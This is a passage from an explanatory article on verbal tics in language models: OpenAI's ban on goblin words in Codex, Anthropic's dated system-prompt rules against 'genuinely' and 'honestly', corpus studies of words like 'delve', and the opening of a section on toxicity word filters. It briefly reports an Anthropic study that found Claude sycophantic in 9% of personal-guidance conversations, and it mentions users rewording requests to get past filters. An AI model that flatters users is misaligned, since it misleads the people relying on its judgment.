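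A rule against creature words may also be too narrow. The Nerdy reward was for a playful style, and mentioning creatures was one way to achieve it. Ace Linguist noticed "chaos" alongside "gremlin", and a rule about animals doesn't cover "chaos". The surrounding instructions may encourage playfulness. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the passage that contains the rule also includes an instruction to match the tone of the final answer to the model's personality. Codex could therefore stop using creature words altogether but keep explaining bugs with other whimsical metaphors.

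Removing the reward needs no list of words, because it acts on what the creature answers had in common. But it can't undo what a model has already learned, and it came too late for the start of GPT-5.5's training. Filtering the training data removes old examples but has the same problem as a blocklist. A filter that matches "goblin" and "raccoon" leaves in an example with "imp" and may remove an ordinary answer about raccoons. OpenAI writes that it filtered training data containing creature words, but it doesn't list the words or explain how it treated legitimate uses.

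### After GPT-5.5

It is unclear from the public record whether the instructions for GPT-5.6 still include the rule. Codex is open source, and *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, a change to its code that sayan-oai proposed in the summer of 2026, updated those instructions. The description of the change doesn't mention goblins or any other creature.

The goblin case does show another source of delay. The public development version of Codex already had the new instructions, but the stable version still had the old ones, so the change had to go into an extra release. A developer can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but if the prompt ships with a program, users may have to wait for an update.

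Outsiders have even less evidence about ChatGPT. Willison notes that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so users may not know whether ChatGPT's prompt contains a rule about goblins.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* covers a different set of tics. It warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt against them. The guide's list includes "delve", "foster", "leverage", "importantly" and "genuinely", a word that Anthropic also restricts in its prompt for Claude. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, dates a news report about the list to 5 September 2026. The list contains no creatures, but the guide is advice for other companies' prompts, so their absence doesn't show whether Codex still has its own rule about them. It may mean that the changes to training worked, but OpenAI gives no goblin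 counts for GPT-6.

The words on the new list don't seem to be replacements for the creature words. Ace Linguist had observed that most typical ChatGPT words come from business or formal language, while the gremlins appeared when the model wrote casually. "Leverage" doesn't serve the same purpose in a sentence as "goblin", and ChatGPT already used both kinds of words before OpenAI banned the creatures. A longer list of tics can therefore mean that a company has started to address another habit.

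Some entries in the new list, however, are closely related. One sentence of the prompt forbids "This isn't about X. It's about Y." and another forbids contrasts of the form "X, not Y". OpenAI again combines examples with categories, here "vague qualifiers" and "canned transitions". It also offers developers a positive instruction to use familiar words and precise verbs, which doesn't mention any of the unwanted phrases. It recommends that developers test these prompts on their own tasks, and it publishes no results of its own.

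By November 2026 the advice had changed again. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a guide to models that launched on 17 November. One of the guide's prompts is meant to keep abbreviations and jargon from the model's reasoning out of its final answers, and the article mentions no rule about creatures. The guide also suggests that developers reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already briefer than earlier models. A rule about goblins can become outdated too. If later training has removed the habit, the rule only adds six strange words to the prompt, and a developer can only find out by running the model without it.

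## Claude's "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward"

Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see when the company told Claude to avoid a word and when it dropped the rule. The prompts don't show how often the models used the word before or after.

### When the rule came and went

In Anthropic's archive *System Prompts* (2026), the January prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 has no rule against "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". The prompt for Opus 4.6, less than three weeks later, included a sentence instructing Claude to avoid all three, with no reason given. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6, a model for everyday use, had the same sentence. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer included it.

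Fable 5, the first of a new line of models above Opus, came out in June. Its prompt, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), doesn't include the rule either. Anthropic restored the rule in September, this time with a reason, in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic translates the titles of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.

| Date of the prompt (2026) | Model | Rule against the three words |
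|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Opus 4.5 | None |
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Yes, without a reason |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, without a reason |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | None |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | None |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Yes, with a reason |
| 9 November | Opus 5 | Yes, with a reason, plus a rule that names "honest caveat" |

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumes that Anthropic removed the rule because the new model no longer had the habit. Anthropic may instead have been clearing out old instructions, since the same revision dropped a second style rule, against describing actions between asterisks. Only the rule about the three words came back in September. Restoring an old text would have brought back both rules, which suggests that someone at Anthropic had seen the habit in a newer model.

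The prompts use the words they forbid. The prompt for Opus 4.6 bans "honestly" and also tells Claude to own its mistakes "honestly". Fable 5.1 is supposed to avoid "genuinely" but to acknowledge people's bad experiences "genuinely". These uses are harmless, because the adverbs describe how Claude should act rather than stress that a claim is sincere. But they add mentions of the banned words, which a model may repeat.

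The rule grew from seven words in February to 34 in September. Anthropic now explains that Claude is honest by default and doesn't need to convince people with such modifiers, "which come off as disingenuous". That reason also covers "frankly", "truly" and "to be honest", so a model that applies it as well as the list would avoid them too. "Straightforward" fits less well, since calling a repair straightforward isn't a claim about anyone's sincerity.

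Before September, outsiders could only guess the rule's purpose. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, an AI-generated analysis whose publisher hadn't verified most of its findings, counts the rule among several attempts to make Claude seem less human. Anthropic later gave a different reason. A model given only the three words also has to infer the purpose, and a wrong inference leads to mistakes about which other words to avoid.

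By November the list had grown. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps the rule and its reason, and adds a paragraph on plain writing. Claude should avoid "mannered devices", including asides between dashes, the "not X, but Y" pattern, and stock phrases such as "worth noting" or "honest caveat". The paragraph combines examples with a category and a positive instruction, much like OpenAI's advice for GPT-6. The prompt still contains an aside between dashes and the phrase "genuinely contested".

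### The 2025 rule against opening with praise

An earlier rule had a similar history. In May 2025, Anthropic told the new Claude 4 models never to start a response by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". About a month earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn complaints for flattering its users.

Because the rule ends with a category, it also bans "wonderful". But it covers only the start of a response and only praise for questions, ideas and observations. Read literally, it allows praise in the second sentence. It arguably also allows "You're absolutely right", which agrees with the user without calling anything good.

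According to *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts*, all Claude 4 models had this rule from May to August 2025, Sonnet lost it in September and Opus in November, and it hadn't returned by April 2026. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's published archive partly confirms this, since its prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't contain the rule.

In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) suggests why rules like this might come and go. He calls the three-word rule a "hot fix", a programmer's term for a quick repair to software already in use. He suggests that either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or someone reported it too late. If he is right, the rule should disappear once training has removed the habit.

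The prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to count letters step by step and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. Anthropic removed both instructions for Claude 4, and the new model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. This is some evidence that training replaced the old rules, but it comes from a single question about one of the two habits, so it can't show that this happened in general.

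The three-word rule only partly fits this account. Anthropic dropped it in April, as one would expect after successful training, but needed it again in September for another model. Training may never have removed the habit, even though the rule was no longer in the prompt for Opus 4.7. Or the habit may have been gone from Opus 4.7 and come back in the training of a later model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. The prompts don't show which happened, because Anthropic could have deleted the rule in either case.

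Flattery, unlike the three words, has a published rate. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of these conversations and in 38% of those about spirituality. These figures measure meaning and have a proper denominator, but sycophancy includes much more than praise in the first sentence. The figures also don't compare Claude with and without the rule, so they can't show whether removing it made a difference.

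### What users noticed

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid. By that reasoning, the three-word rule is good evidence that Anthropic saw the habit and disliked it, but it doesn't show how often the words appeared.

User reports have the same limitation. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), a post about Fable 5.1, describes the three words as a common complaint about Claude's style. One user in an online discussion thought that Claude models from 4.6 to 5, especially 4.8, constantly used the word "honest". Opus 4.6 had the rule in Anthropic's apps, but "honest" wasn't on the list and the user didn't say which product they used, so the comment is only a possible sign that the rule didn't work.

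Some users wrote their own bans on "genuinely" and similar phrases. The website AI Productivity reports that some had partial success, while others found that long lists of instructions made Claude's answers stilted and robotic. The site gives no counts and is a weak source, but the mixed results it reports agree with the experiments on written bans.

The number of complaints about a word doesn't show how often Claude uses it unless we also know the number of conversations. Suppose 300 people complain about "honestly" in March and 900 in September. If the number of conversations also tripled, Claude may be using the word as often per conversation as before. It could even be using the word less often if readers had learned to notice it, and a published rule that names three words gives readers a reason to look for them.

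The complaints are more useful for finding candidates, because people who read Claude's answers every day will notice expressions that nobody at Anthropic has thought of counting. "Honest caveat" seems to be one. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported the phrase in 2026, and Anthropic named it in a prompt that November.

### Whether the rule produced "honest caveat"

Anthropic bans "honestly", users begin to see "honest caveat", and Anthropic bans that too. At first sight this looks like displacement, and the new phrase can serve the same purpose as the old word. In both "Honest caveat: this may be slow" and "Honestly, this may be slow", the writer claims to be candid.

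The main difficulty is that Claude Code's prompt may not have contained the rule, in which case the rule can't have produced the phrase there. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps but not for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's archive, updates to the published prompts don't apply to the Claude API, which other companies' programs use to access the models.

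Even the published prompts for the apps are incomplete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model described detailed instructions for the tool and attributed them to additional blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. A model's description of its own prompt is not fully reliable, but a rule missing from the published text may still be in the product.

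The dates offer little support for the displacement explanation. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both came out without the rule in their app prompts, so for part of 2026 people could use recent Claude models that had no written ban. "Honest caveat" could have become common in those models' output without a list of banned words causing it.

Training could still have caused displacement. If Anthropic penalised "honestly" during training, the effect would have carried over to every product that uses the model, including Claude Code. Breunig's remark that the habit may have been hard to train out assumes that Anthropic tried something like this, but that is a guess, and the prompts contain no information about it.

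A common cause explains the same observations with fewer assumptions. If training favoured answers that sound candid, it would have made "honestly", "genuinely" and "honest caveat" all more frequent, in both the apps and Claude Code. People would have noticed the single words first because they fit into more sentences. On the present evidence, this explanation is more likely than displacement, though nobody has published the counts that would confirm it.

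A user could run this test cheaply through the API, which doesn't add the app prompt, by sending the same questions to the same model twice, once with the published prompt and once with the rule deleted from it. If 5% of answers contained an unlisted phrase with "honest" without the rule and 8% with it, the test would need about 1,060 answers in each condition, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. Both conditions would lack the unpublished blocks, so the rates might differ from those in the apps.

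Bullet points may be a better example of displacement in Claude. The prompt for Fable 5 called for reports and explanations without bullets. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", by which he means curt points packed into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

Here the restriction was certainly in the apps, and the substitute is what we would expect if the model followed the rule literally. The prompt for Fable 5.1 relaxes the restriction on the grounds that formatting can seem too formal in a friendly or personal chat. Still, Breunig's description is one reader's judgement of two models, without a comparison to the same models under a different prompt. A preference for short points could also come from training, in which case the paragraphs would be just as dense without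 the rule.

### The constitution as a common cause

Some people trace the words to Anthropic's constitution, a long document about the character and values the company wants Claude to have. By one count, "genuine" and "genuinely" appear in it 46 times. Anthropic uses the document in training, so Claude might have learned its vocabulary along with its values. This would also explain the spread of related expressions, since training on a text that often discusses honesty would encourage "honest" as well as "honestly".

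The count of 46 is also hard to interpret without the document's length. It would be 4.6 uses per 1,000 words in a 10,000-word document, but about 0.9 in a 50,000-word one. Even a high rate would have to be compared with the rate in similar texts, because any essay on character is likely to contain "genuine" fairly often. The count doesn't cover "straightforward", the third word on the list.

The constitution could have given Claude the habit before Anthropic published it in January 2026, if a version of the text was already used in training. The usual objection, that the habit predates publication, overlooks this. Willison recounts that Richard Weiss, a Claude user, got Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document of this kind in late 2025, shortly after the model's release. The document wasn't in the system prompt, so the model had apparently learned it in training.

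*Claude 4.5 Opus Soul Document Diff*, an unofficial comparison of two versions of that text, shows that the earlier version already used the word. Its opening paragraph says that Anthropic "genuinely believes" it may be building a dangerous technology. Habits in Opus 4.5 and later models are therefore compatible with the conjecture, regardless of when the document was published. A real counterexample would have to be a model trained before any version of the document existed, and counts from its answers would have to show that it used the words as often.

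Claude might also pick up "genuinely" from the people who write for it. Anthropic uses the word even in prompts that forbid it, so it may simply be part of the house style. If so, it probably appears in many of the texts that Anthropic writes for training, and removing it from the constitution alone would do little to reduce Claude's use of it.

Anthropic could test whether its constitution causes the habit by training two copies of a model, one on the constitution as it is and one on a version with "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" edited out, and counting how often each copy uses those words. Outsiders can only check whether the habit grew stronger in models trained on the document, and those models differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

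### Rules in the same prompt that cover rewordings

The prompt for Fable 5.1 also contains two rules that Fable 5's did not, one against reproducing song lyrics and other texts and one against drawing known characters. Willison doubts that the timing is a coincidence, because news broke within days of the change that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data.

The lyrics rule is written to prevent workarounds. It applies to a chorus, the last lines of a song, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and claims to have written. Once Claude has declined a request, it should also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude has to rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's claim.

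The rule for pictures goes further. Claude should judge a request by "what the finished picture would add up to, not by what it names". In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. Claude should recognise Sonic and decline to draw him, even though the request doesn't name him. Claude also mustn't substitute other elements that still combine into the same recognisable image.

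Under an equivalent rule for style, Claude would avoid any phrase that serves only to vouch for Claude's sincerity. The reason added in September comes close to that rule. The same prompt also has a new requirement that every word "mean something different and additive", with a note that clichés usually don't add meaning. A model that followed this passage would avoid "honest caveat", although the prompt doesn't mention the phrase.

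Such rules are easier to write for characters than for style. Sonic has a known appearance, so the model can compare a planned picture with it. The model has no such reference for "honestly", which is padding in some sentences but not in others. The rule for pictures also takes about 300 words and two worked examples, and it allows some unnecessary refusals. That may be worthwhile to avoid a lawsuit, but few developers would devote as much of their prompt to three words.

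Anthropic sometimes expands a list instead of replacing it with a principle. Breunig worked from an unofficial copy of the prompts that contains more than the company publishes. In it, a list of financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive became longer and gained exceptions for rent, loan payments and savings goals. Breunig takes this as a sign that the old version had caused enough problems to need a rewrite. By contrast, the web search instructions became more general. They used to suggest between one and ten searches depending on the question, and now call for as many as Claude needs and no more.

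There are no published figures on how well the rules for lyrics and characters work. Willison tried the request for the hedgehog banner, and Fable 5.1 declined to draw Sonic. It offered "a grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead, the same substitute that appears in Anthropic's example. This was an easy test because he copied the request from the prompt, and a single attempt can't show how the model handles other characters. But it does show that the model can repeat an example substitute almost word for word, and Willison wonders whether Fable 5.1 will now mention axolotls slightly more often.

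## Word counts in large collections of text

Many scientists now write or edit with language models, and databases hold abstracts written long before these tools existed, so anyone can compare a word's frequency today with its frequency in earlier years. The counts cover millions of texts, but they measure published text rather than the models' direct output.

### How to measure excess vocabulary

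*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The paper makes the same comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

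For each word, they calculated f, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they used 2021 and 2022 to project the expected share e for 2024:

$$e_{2024} = f_{2022} + 2 \cdot \max(f_{2022} - f_{2021},\ 0)$$

If a word was already becoming more common, the formula extends that growth at the same pace for two more years. If it was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 level, which makes the estimated excess smaller than continuing the decline would. For example, a word that appeared in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022 has an expected share of 0.16% in 2024. If it appears in 0.80% that year, it is five times as frequent as expected.

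"Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected in 2024, "underscores" 13.8 times and "showcasing" 10.7 times. Words that are already common can't increase by such large multiples, but the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The number of words that passed the researchers' thresholds was 454, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Nearly all the 2021 words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were style words, most of them verbs.

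The excess also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that went through a language model. If nothing else explains the extra uses of "potential", that minimum is 5.2%. To find a higher minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "additionally", gave 13.4%. Their main estimate is the average of the two, at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

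Counting a group of words this way comes close to measuring a class share, because the result stays the same if a writer swaps one word in the group for another.

The projection can't show whether language models started the trend. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, examined 135 words and phrases that earlier studies had linked to language models. In 2024, 103 of them were clearly more frequent than usual. But as a group they had started to rise in 2020, while a control group of ordinary medical phrases stayed fairly stable. Scientists may have begun to favour some of these words on their own, and the models may then have learned that preference and amplified it.

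### What happened after "delve" became notorious

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word frequencies month by month in nearly 1.3 million abstracts submitted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and December 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm", "pivotal" and "showcasing" rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, then began to fall around April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than human authors do, kept falling.

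Geng and Trotta think authors started to avoid the notorious words. Use of those words began to fall before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, though other researchers had attributed the fall to that model. The words whose use kept rising had also received less publicity. The two papers that singled out words such as "pivotal" and "intricate" had 58 and 87 citations, while Geng and Trotta's earlier paper on "significant" had 11. A common word like "significant" also arouses less suspicion.

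The timing is good evidence about the start of the fall but weak evidence about the months after May, when authors could use the new model. OpenAI could have adjusted the older model before May without announcing it. Authors and models may both have contributed to the fall.

More recent counts show that the fall continued for some words but not others. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) covers 80 words linked to language models, 30 of which became less common in 2025. The table lists a few of these words and the share of articles that contain each.

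| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| leverage | 2.0% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| fostering | 1.4% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| nuanced | 0.8% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| transformative | 0.6% | 3.0% | 5.6% |

"Leverage" had more than tripled by 2024, while "delve" was still rising from year to year. Data from 2024 and 2025 alone would leave out this early growth and could suggest that "leverage" had replaced "delve". The growth of "leverage" also didn't speed up when "delve" fell. It gained 3.5 percentage points in 2024 and 3.3 in 2025. "Fostering" and "nuanced" also gained less in 2025 than in the year before, and only "transformative" gained more. People seem to have noticed at least "leverage", "fostering" and "nuanced" only after the words had been spreading for some time. OpenAI's prompt against verbal tics in GPT-6 named "leverage"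 and "foster" in 2026, about three years after both had begun to spread through scientific articles.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracks 17 marker words in papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of the words had more than doubled from their level in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 had dropped below that level, and only six of the 17 were at more than double it. If both counts are right, at least two of these six must have risen above double after 2024, so some listed words were still rising while others fell.

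Words also go in and out of fashion in academic writing without language models. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* compared 2022–2025 with eight earlier three-year periods. Among the 100 words that changed most in each period, more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. The paper suggests that authors may be adapting to the risk of detection, but it doesn't test whether a change of models could explain the pattern instead.

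### Whether the habit faded along with the words

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tracks a fixed set of 251 marker words in about 1.2 million full-text biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one of these words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. The words came from a list based on 2024 abstracts, so the old vocabulary as a whole was still spreading the year "delve" fell. The marker words should have declined as a group if authors had stopped using language models or the models had stopped writing in their usual style.

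That share can't rise much further, which makes it a poor guide to how many papers a model has touched. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore calculate the proportion β of papers written with a model's help. If the observed share of papers with a marker word is f and the share expected from human writing is e, then

$$\beta \ge \frac{f - e}{1 - e}$$

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Models can add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. To produce the extra 17 percentage points, they must have been used on at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or about 25%.

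Using large groups of words instead of one gives estimates of 31% for abstracts in 2024, 53% for abstracts in 2025, and 89% for full papers in December 2025. The method came within two percentage points of the right answer in simulated data, but it assumes that human authors would have followed the old trend for three more years. Holzwarth and colleagues note that authors may instead pick up the models' words, which would make the estimate too high, or avoid them, which would make it too low.

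The conference papers support the same conclusion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that the trend in marker words reversed in 2026, but the trends in its broader measures of style and variety did not. A detector built on the vocabulary of 2023 and 2024 would therefore find fewer machine-assisted papers even if their number stayed the same. The paper concludes that the 2024 spike belonged to a single generation of models, which is plausible. But it also mentions that authors may have avoided the words, and its counts fit either explanation.

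*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) addresses the problem by choosing 15 markers, such as "crucial", "potential" and "these", whose trends Geng and Trotta had not seen change after the publicity. All 15 became more frequent in 2023 or 2024. This is a sensible fix, but it works only as long as authors and developers ignore the words on the new list. The paper also points out that words models use less than people do would be harder to evade. Few authors would think to add more instances of "is", though they can easily delete "delve".

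### Whether rising words replaced their synonyms

If "underscore" simply replaced "emphasize" and "highlight", those two words should have become rarer as it spread. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) call this the replacement hypothesis. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, their study, is the most direct test of substitution in a large collection of texts.

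They started with 32 words that other researchers had linked to language models and looked up their synonyms in Merriam-Webster's online thesaurus. Many of the synonyms don't suit academic writing ("surf" is listed for "delve"), so they had GPT-4o mini choose the five most relevant for each word. They then compared how often each word occurred per million words of PubMed abstracts in 2020 and 2024. They used software to label parts of speech so they could count the noun "potential" separately from the adjective.

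| Rising word | Change | Synonyms that rose | Synonyms that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| meticulously | +992% | comprehensively +119%, thoroughly +63%, rigorously +44%, precisely +14% | carefully −10% |
| underscore (verb) | +766% | emphasize +181%, highlight +79%, accentuate +47%, reinforce +3% | stress −3% |
| showcase (verb) | +508% | exhibit +76%, reveal +29%, demonstrate +20% | illustrate −14%, present −7% |
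| surpass | +348% | outperform +103%, transcend +95%, exceed +34%, eclipse +8% | outstrip −29% |
| significant | +27% | notable +264%, noteworthy +154%, substantial +53% | important −23% |

In these five groups, 18 of the 24 synonyms became more frequent. Galpin and colleagues found the same in most of their other groups, and they reject the replacement hypothesis. They think authors and models added emphasis where earlier abstracts had none, rather than exchanging one word for another. For example, a sentence that used to only report a result now also "underscores" or "highlights" its importance.

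The percentages are more compatible with replacement than this conclusion suggests, because they don't account for how common each word is. "Showcase" rose from 3.2 to about 19.5 uses per million words, a gain of about 16. If "present" had hypothetically stood at 500 uses per million in 2020, its 7% fall would be a loss of 35, about twice what "showcase" gained. Finding out whether a group of synonyms grew as a whole requires adding up the uses of all its words. The result may also be biased because GPT-4o mini could have chosen synonyms that language models use often, and those are the words most likely to have risen.

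Even so, "underscore" is unlikely to have been replacing "emphasize", because "emphasize" nearly tripled. The fall of "important" is the best candidate for a real substitution, since "significant", "notable" and "crucial" all became more common. Galpin and colleagues followed this up by listing 72 words that had declined for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT write 8,187 new versions of abstracts from 2020, using only keywords. Thirteen of the 72 words, including "important", "declare" and "clearly", were also rarer in ChatGPT's versions. Their decline was much less abrupt than the rise of the marker words, and many had risen and fallen in use for decades.

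*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 59.3% of the 37,534 full-text biomedical papers with "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore". Such overlaps were much smaller in 2022. Some increase would have occurred anyway, because both words had become more common and long papers have room for many words. But the result fits a common cause better than one word replacing the other, which would make papers with one word less likely to contain the other.

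None of this involved a ban, but a developer who blocklisted "underscore" in 2024 would have found "emphasize" and "highlight" already much more common than before.

The results for speech are different. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts on science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty of the marker words occurred in the recordings, and their frequency rose by a weighted average of about 23%. Their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could easily be chance. "Surpass" went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" and "realm" became less frequent.

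Speakers therefore seem to have picked up individual words rather than the whole group, if they took them from language models at all. Anderson and colleagues chose the marker words because they had risen sharply in writing, and people are more likely to notice and repeat a word that suddenly becomes common. The synonyms also held steady as the marker words rose, so the podcasts show no sign of replacement either.

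### "Seam", a newly noticed word

Programmers were among the first to complain about Claude's new habit of using the word "seam". In *Linguistic drift at the frontier*, Pfaffenberger describes how Claude Fable 5 kept using it for the place where two software components meet, where he would have written "interface" or "contract". The term was already in use. When he asked about it, the model cited Michael Feathers's 2004 book on old code.

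Pfaffenberger works for Pydantic, which makes software for building AI agents, and his post introduces a tool that detects and rewrites such words. He had Claude count the pull requests on GitHub (proposed changes to a program, each with a description) that mention "seam". There were 8,149 in 2025 and 685,143 in 2026 up to 2 September, or about 125 times as many per day.

These counts are not adjusted for the total amount of text. The number of pull requests has grown as coding agents have spread, and their descriptions may have become longer. Neither is likely to explain a 125-fold increase, but both would make the change in wording look larger than it is.

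A comparison within 2026 avoids part of this problem. The name "Claude Code" appeared in 45% of the pull requests with "seam" but in only 12.5% of all pull requests. Those that named Claude Code therefore used "seam" 5.7 times as often as the rest:

$$\frac{45/12.5}{55/87.5} \approx 5.7$$

Pull requests that named OpenAI's Codex were also overrepresented, by a factor of 3.0 compared with 3.6 for Claude Code, so the word is not specific to Claude. Pfaffenberger attributes this to other models reading code and comments that Claude has written and repeating its vocabulary. Longer descriptions from all coding agents would produce a similar pattern, and the counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. The weekly figures do point to Claude as the source, since they rise in steps after the releases of Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and Fable 5.

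"Seam" is mainly a public example of how far a habit can spread before someone measures it. There is no evidence that it replaced a word Anthropic had trained away. Pfaffenberger didn't count "interface" or "contract", so it isn't clear whether they declined. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about seven months before the end of his count.

His tool is meant to shorten that delay by drawing up its list automatically. Its 1,000 entries come from comparing 4,319 software descriptions from before 2025 with 1,047 from 2026. Words concentrated in a few documents get less weight, because they tend to reflect the subject. Without that step, the top entry was "agent". However, the older descriptions all came from popular projects and the newer ones didn't, so some entries may reflect the kind of project rather than a model's influence. When the tool finds too many listed words, it can ask another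 language model to rephrase the passage, but that model may overuse certain words too. Pfaffenberger writes that he doesn't yet know whether it works.

### Why published texts can't isolate a ban

A ban on a word would affect only the texts that the restricted model helped to write, and a database doesn't record which texts those are. Kobak and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish one language model from another, or a model's text from text by people who have adopted its words.

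The number of users also changes, which can hide a drop in how often a model uses a word, or make one word seem to replace another. Suppose 20% of authors use a model that puts "delve" into 10% of their abstracts, and nobody else uses the word. It appears in 2% of all abstracts. A year later, 40% of authors use the model, and its developer has cut that rate to 5%. "Delve" still appears in 2% of all abstracts, so the counts don't reveal the cut. Meanwhile, a second word that the model has always put into 10% of its users' abstracts rises from 2% to 4% of all abstracts. It looks like a replacement for "delve", although the model uses it as often as before.

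Authors also edit what models write. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 5% of abstracts from the United Kingdom and 20% of those from China had been processed with a model. They suggest that native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at removing unnatural words. An author who replaces "delve" with "explore" does by hand what a blocklist is supposed to do. A newer model could make the same substitution, and the published text would look identical.

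The subjects people write about also change, and many words can't be cleanly classified as either topic words or style words. For example, "leverage" is a mannerism in most abstracts but a technical term in finance.

### What matched samples from one model would add

Samples from a single model version, written for the same tasks with and without a ban, would remove all of these differences at once. Wu and colleagues, whose review found few comparable measurements of current models, propose recording the exact version, the date, the system prompt and the settings, and then reporting two rates for each expression. One is the share of responses that contain it. The other is the share in which a reader also judges it unnecessary:

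$$I = \frac{\text{responses with the expression}}{\text{all responses}}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{responses with an unnecessary use}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The second rate, U, matters for substitutes. If a ban on "leverage" makes "use" more frequent, I rises for "use", but U may stay near zero because readers don't mind the plain word. If the model writes "harness" instead, both rates may rise, and the developer has gained little. Wu and colleagues also recommend finding candidate expressions in one sample and testing them in another. Otherwise, a word that happened to be frequent in the first sample will seem more typical of the model than it is.

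They add that a ban list can change a model's words without changing its judgment. A model barred from calling a plan "brilliant" can still endorse a bad plan, so a test of praise words should also check whether the model's assessments were sound.

Geng and Trotta ran a small experiment of roughly this kind. They had GPT-4o mini revise abstracts from 2018 to 2025 twice, once with a plain request and once with an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The ban made such words rarer but didn't eliminate them. Geng and Trotta don't discuss what the model wrote in their place. Counting "complex", "key" and "highlighting" in both sets of revisions would show how much of any increase came from the ban, which counts of published papers can't show.

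## Word filters against harmful or forbidden content

A blocklist for verbal tics mostly has to deal with a model's habits, but one for insults, self-harm or a political subject may also have to deal with people who want to express forbidden content and be understood. They can look for wordings that aren't on the list, agree on them with others, and switch to new ones once those are added. A substitute can therefore appear because it was the model's next most likely word or because somebody chose it.

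### What a word filter left in GPT-2's output

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared a word filter with other ways of making a model less offensive. The researchers split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue each first half 25 times. Perspective, a commercial program that detects rude or disrespectful comments, scored every continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

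The word filter used a token ban to block a public list of swear words and slurs. Two alternatives also acted during generation. One raised the logits of tokens typical of harmless text, and the other, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state. The remaining two trained the model further, one on harmless texts only and the other on texts labelled toxic or harmless. The table gives the chance that at least one continuation of a prompt was toxic.

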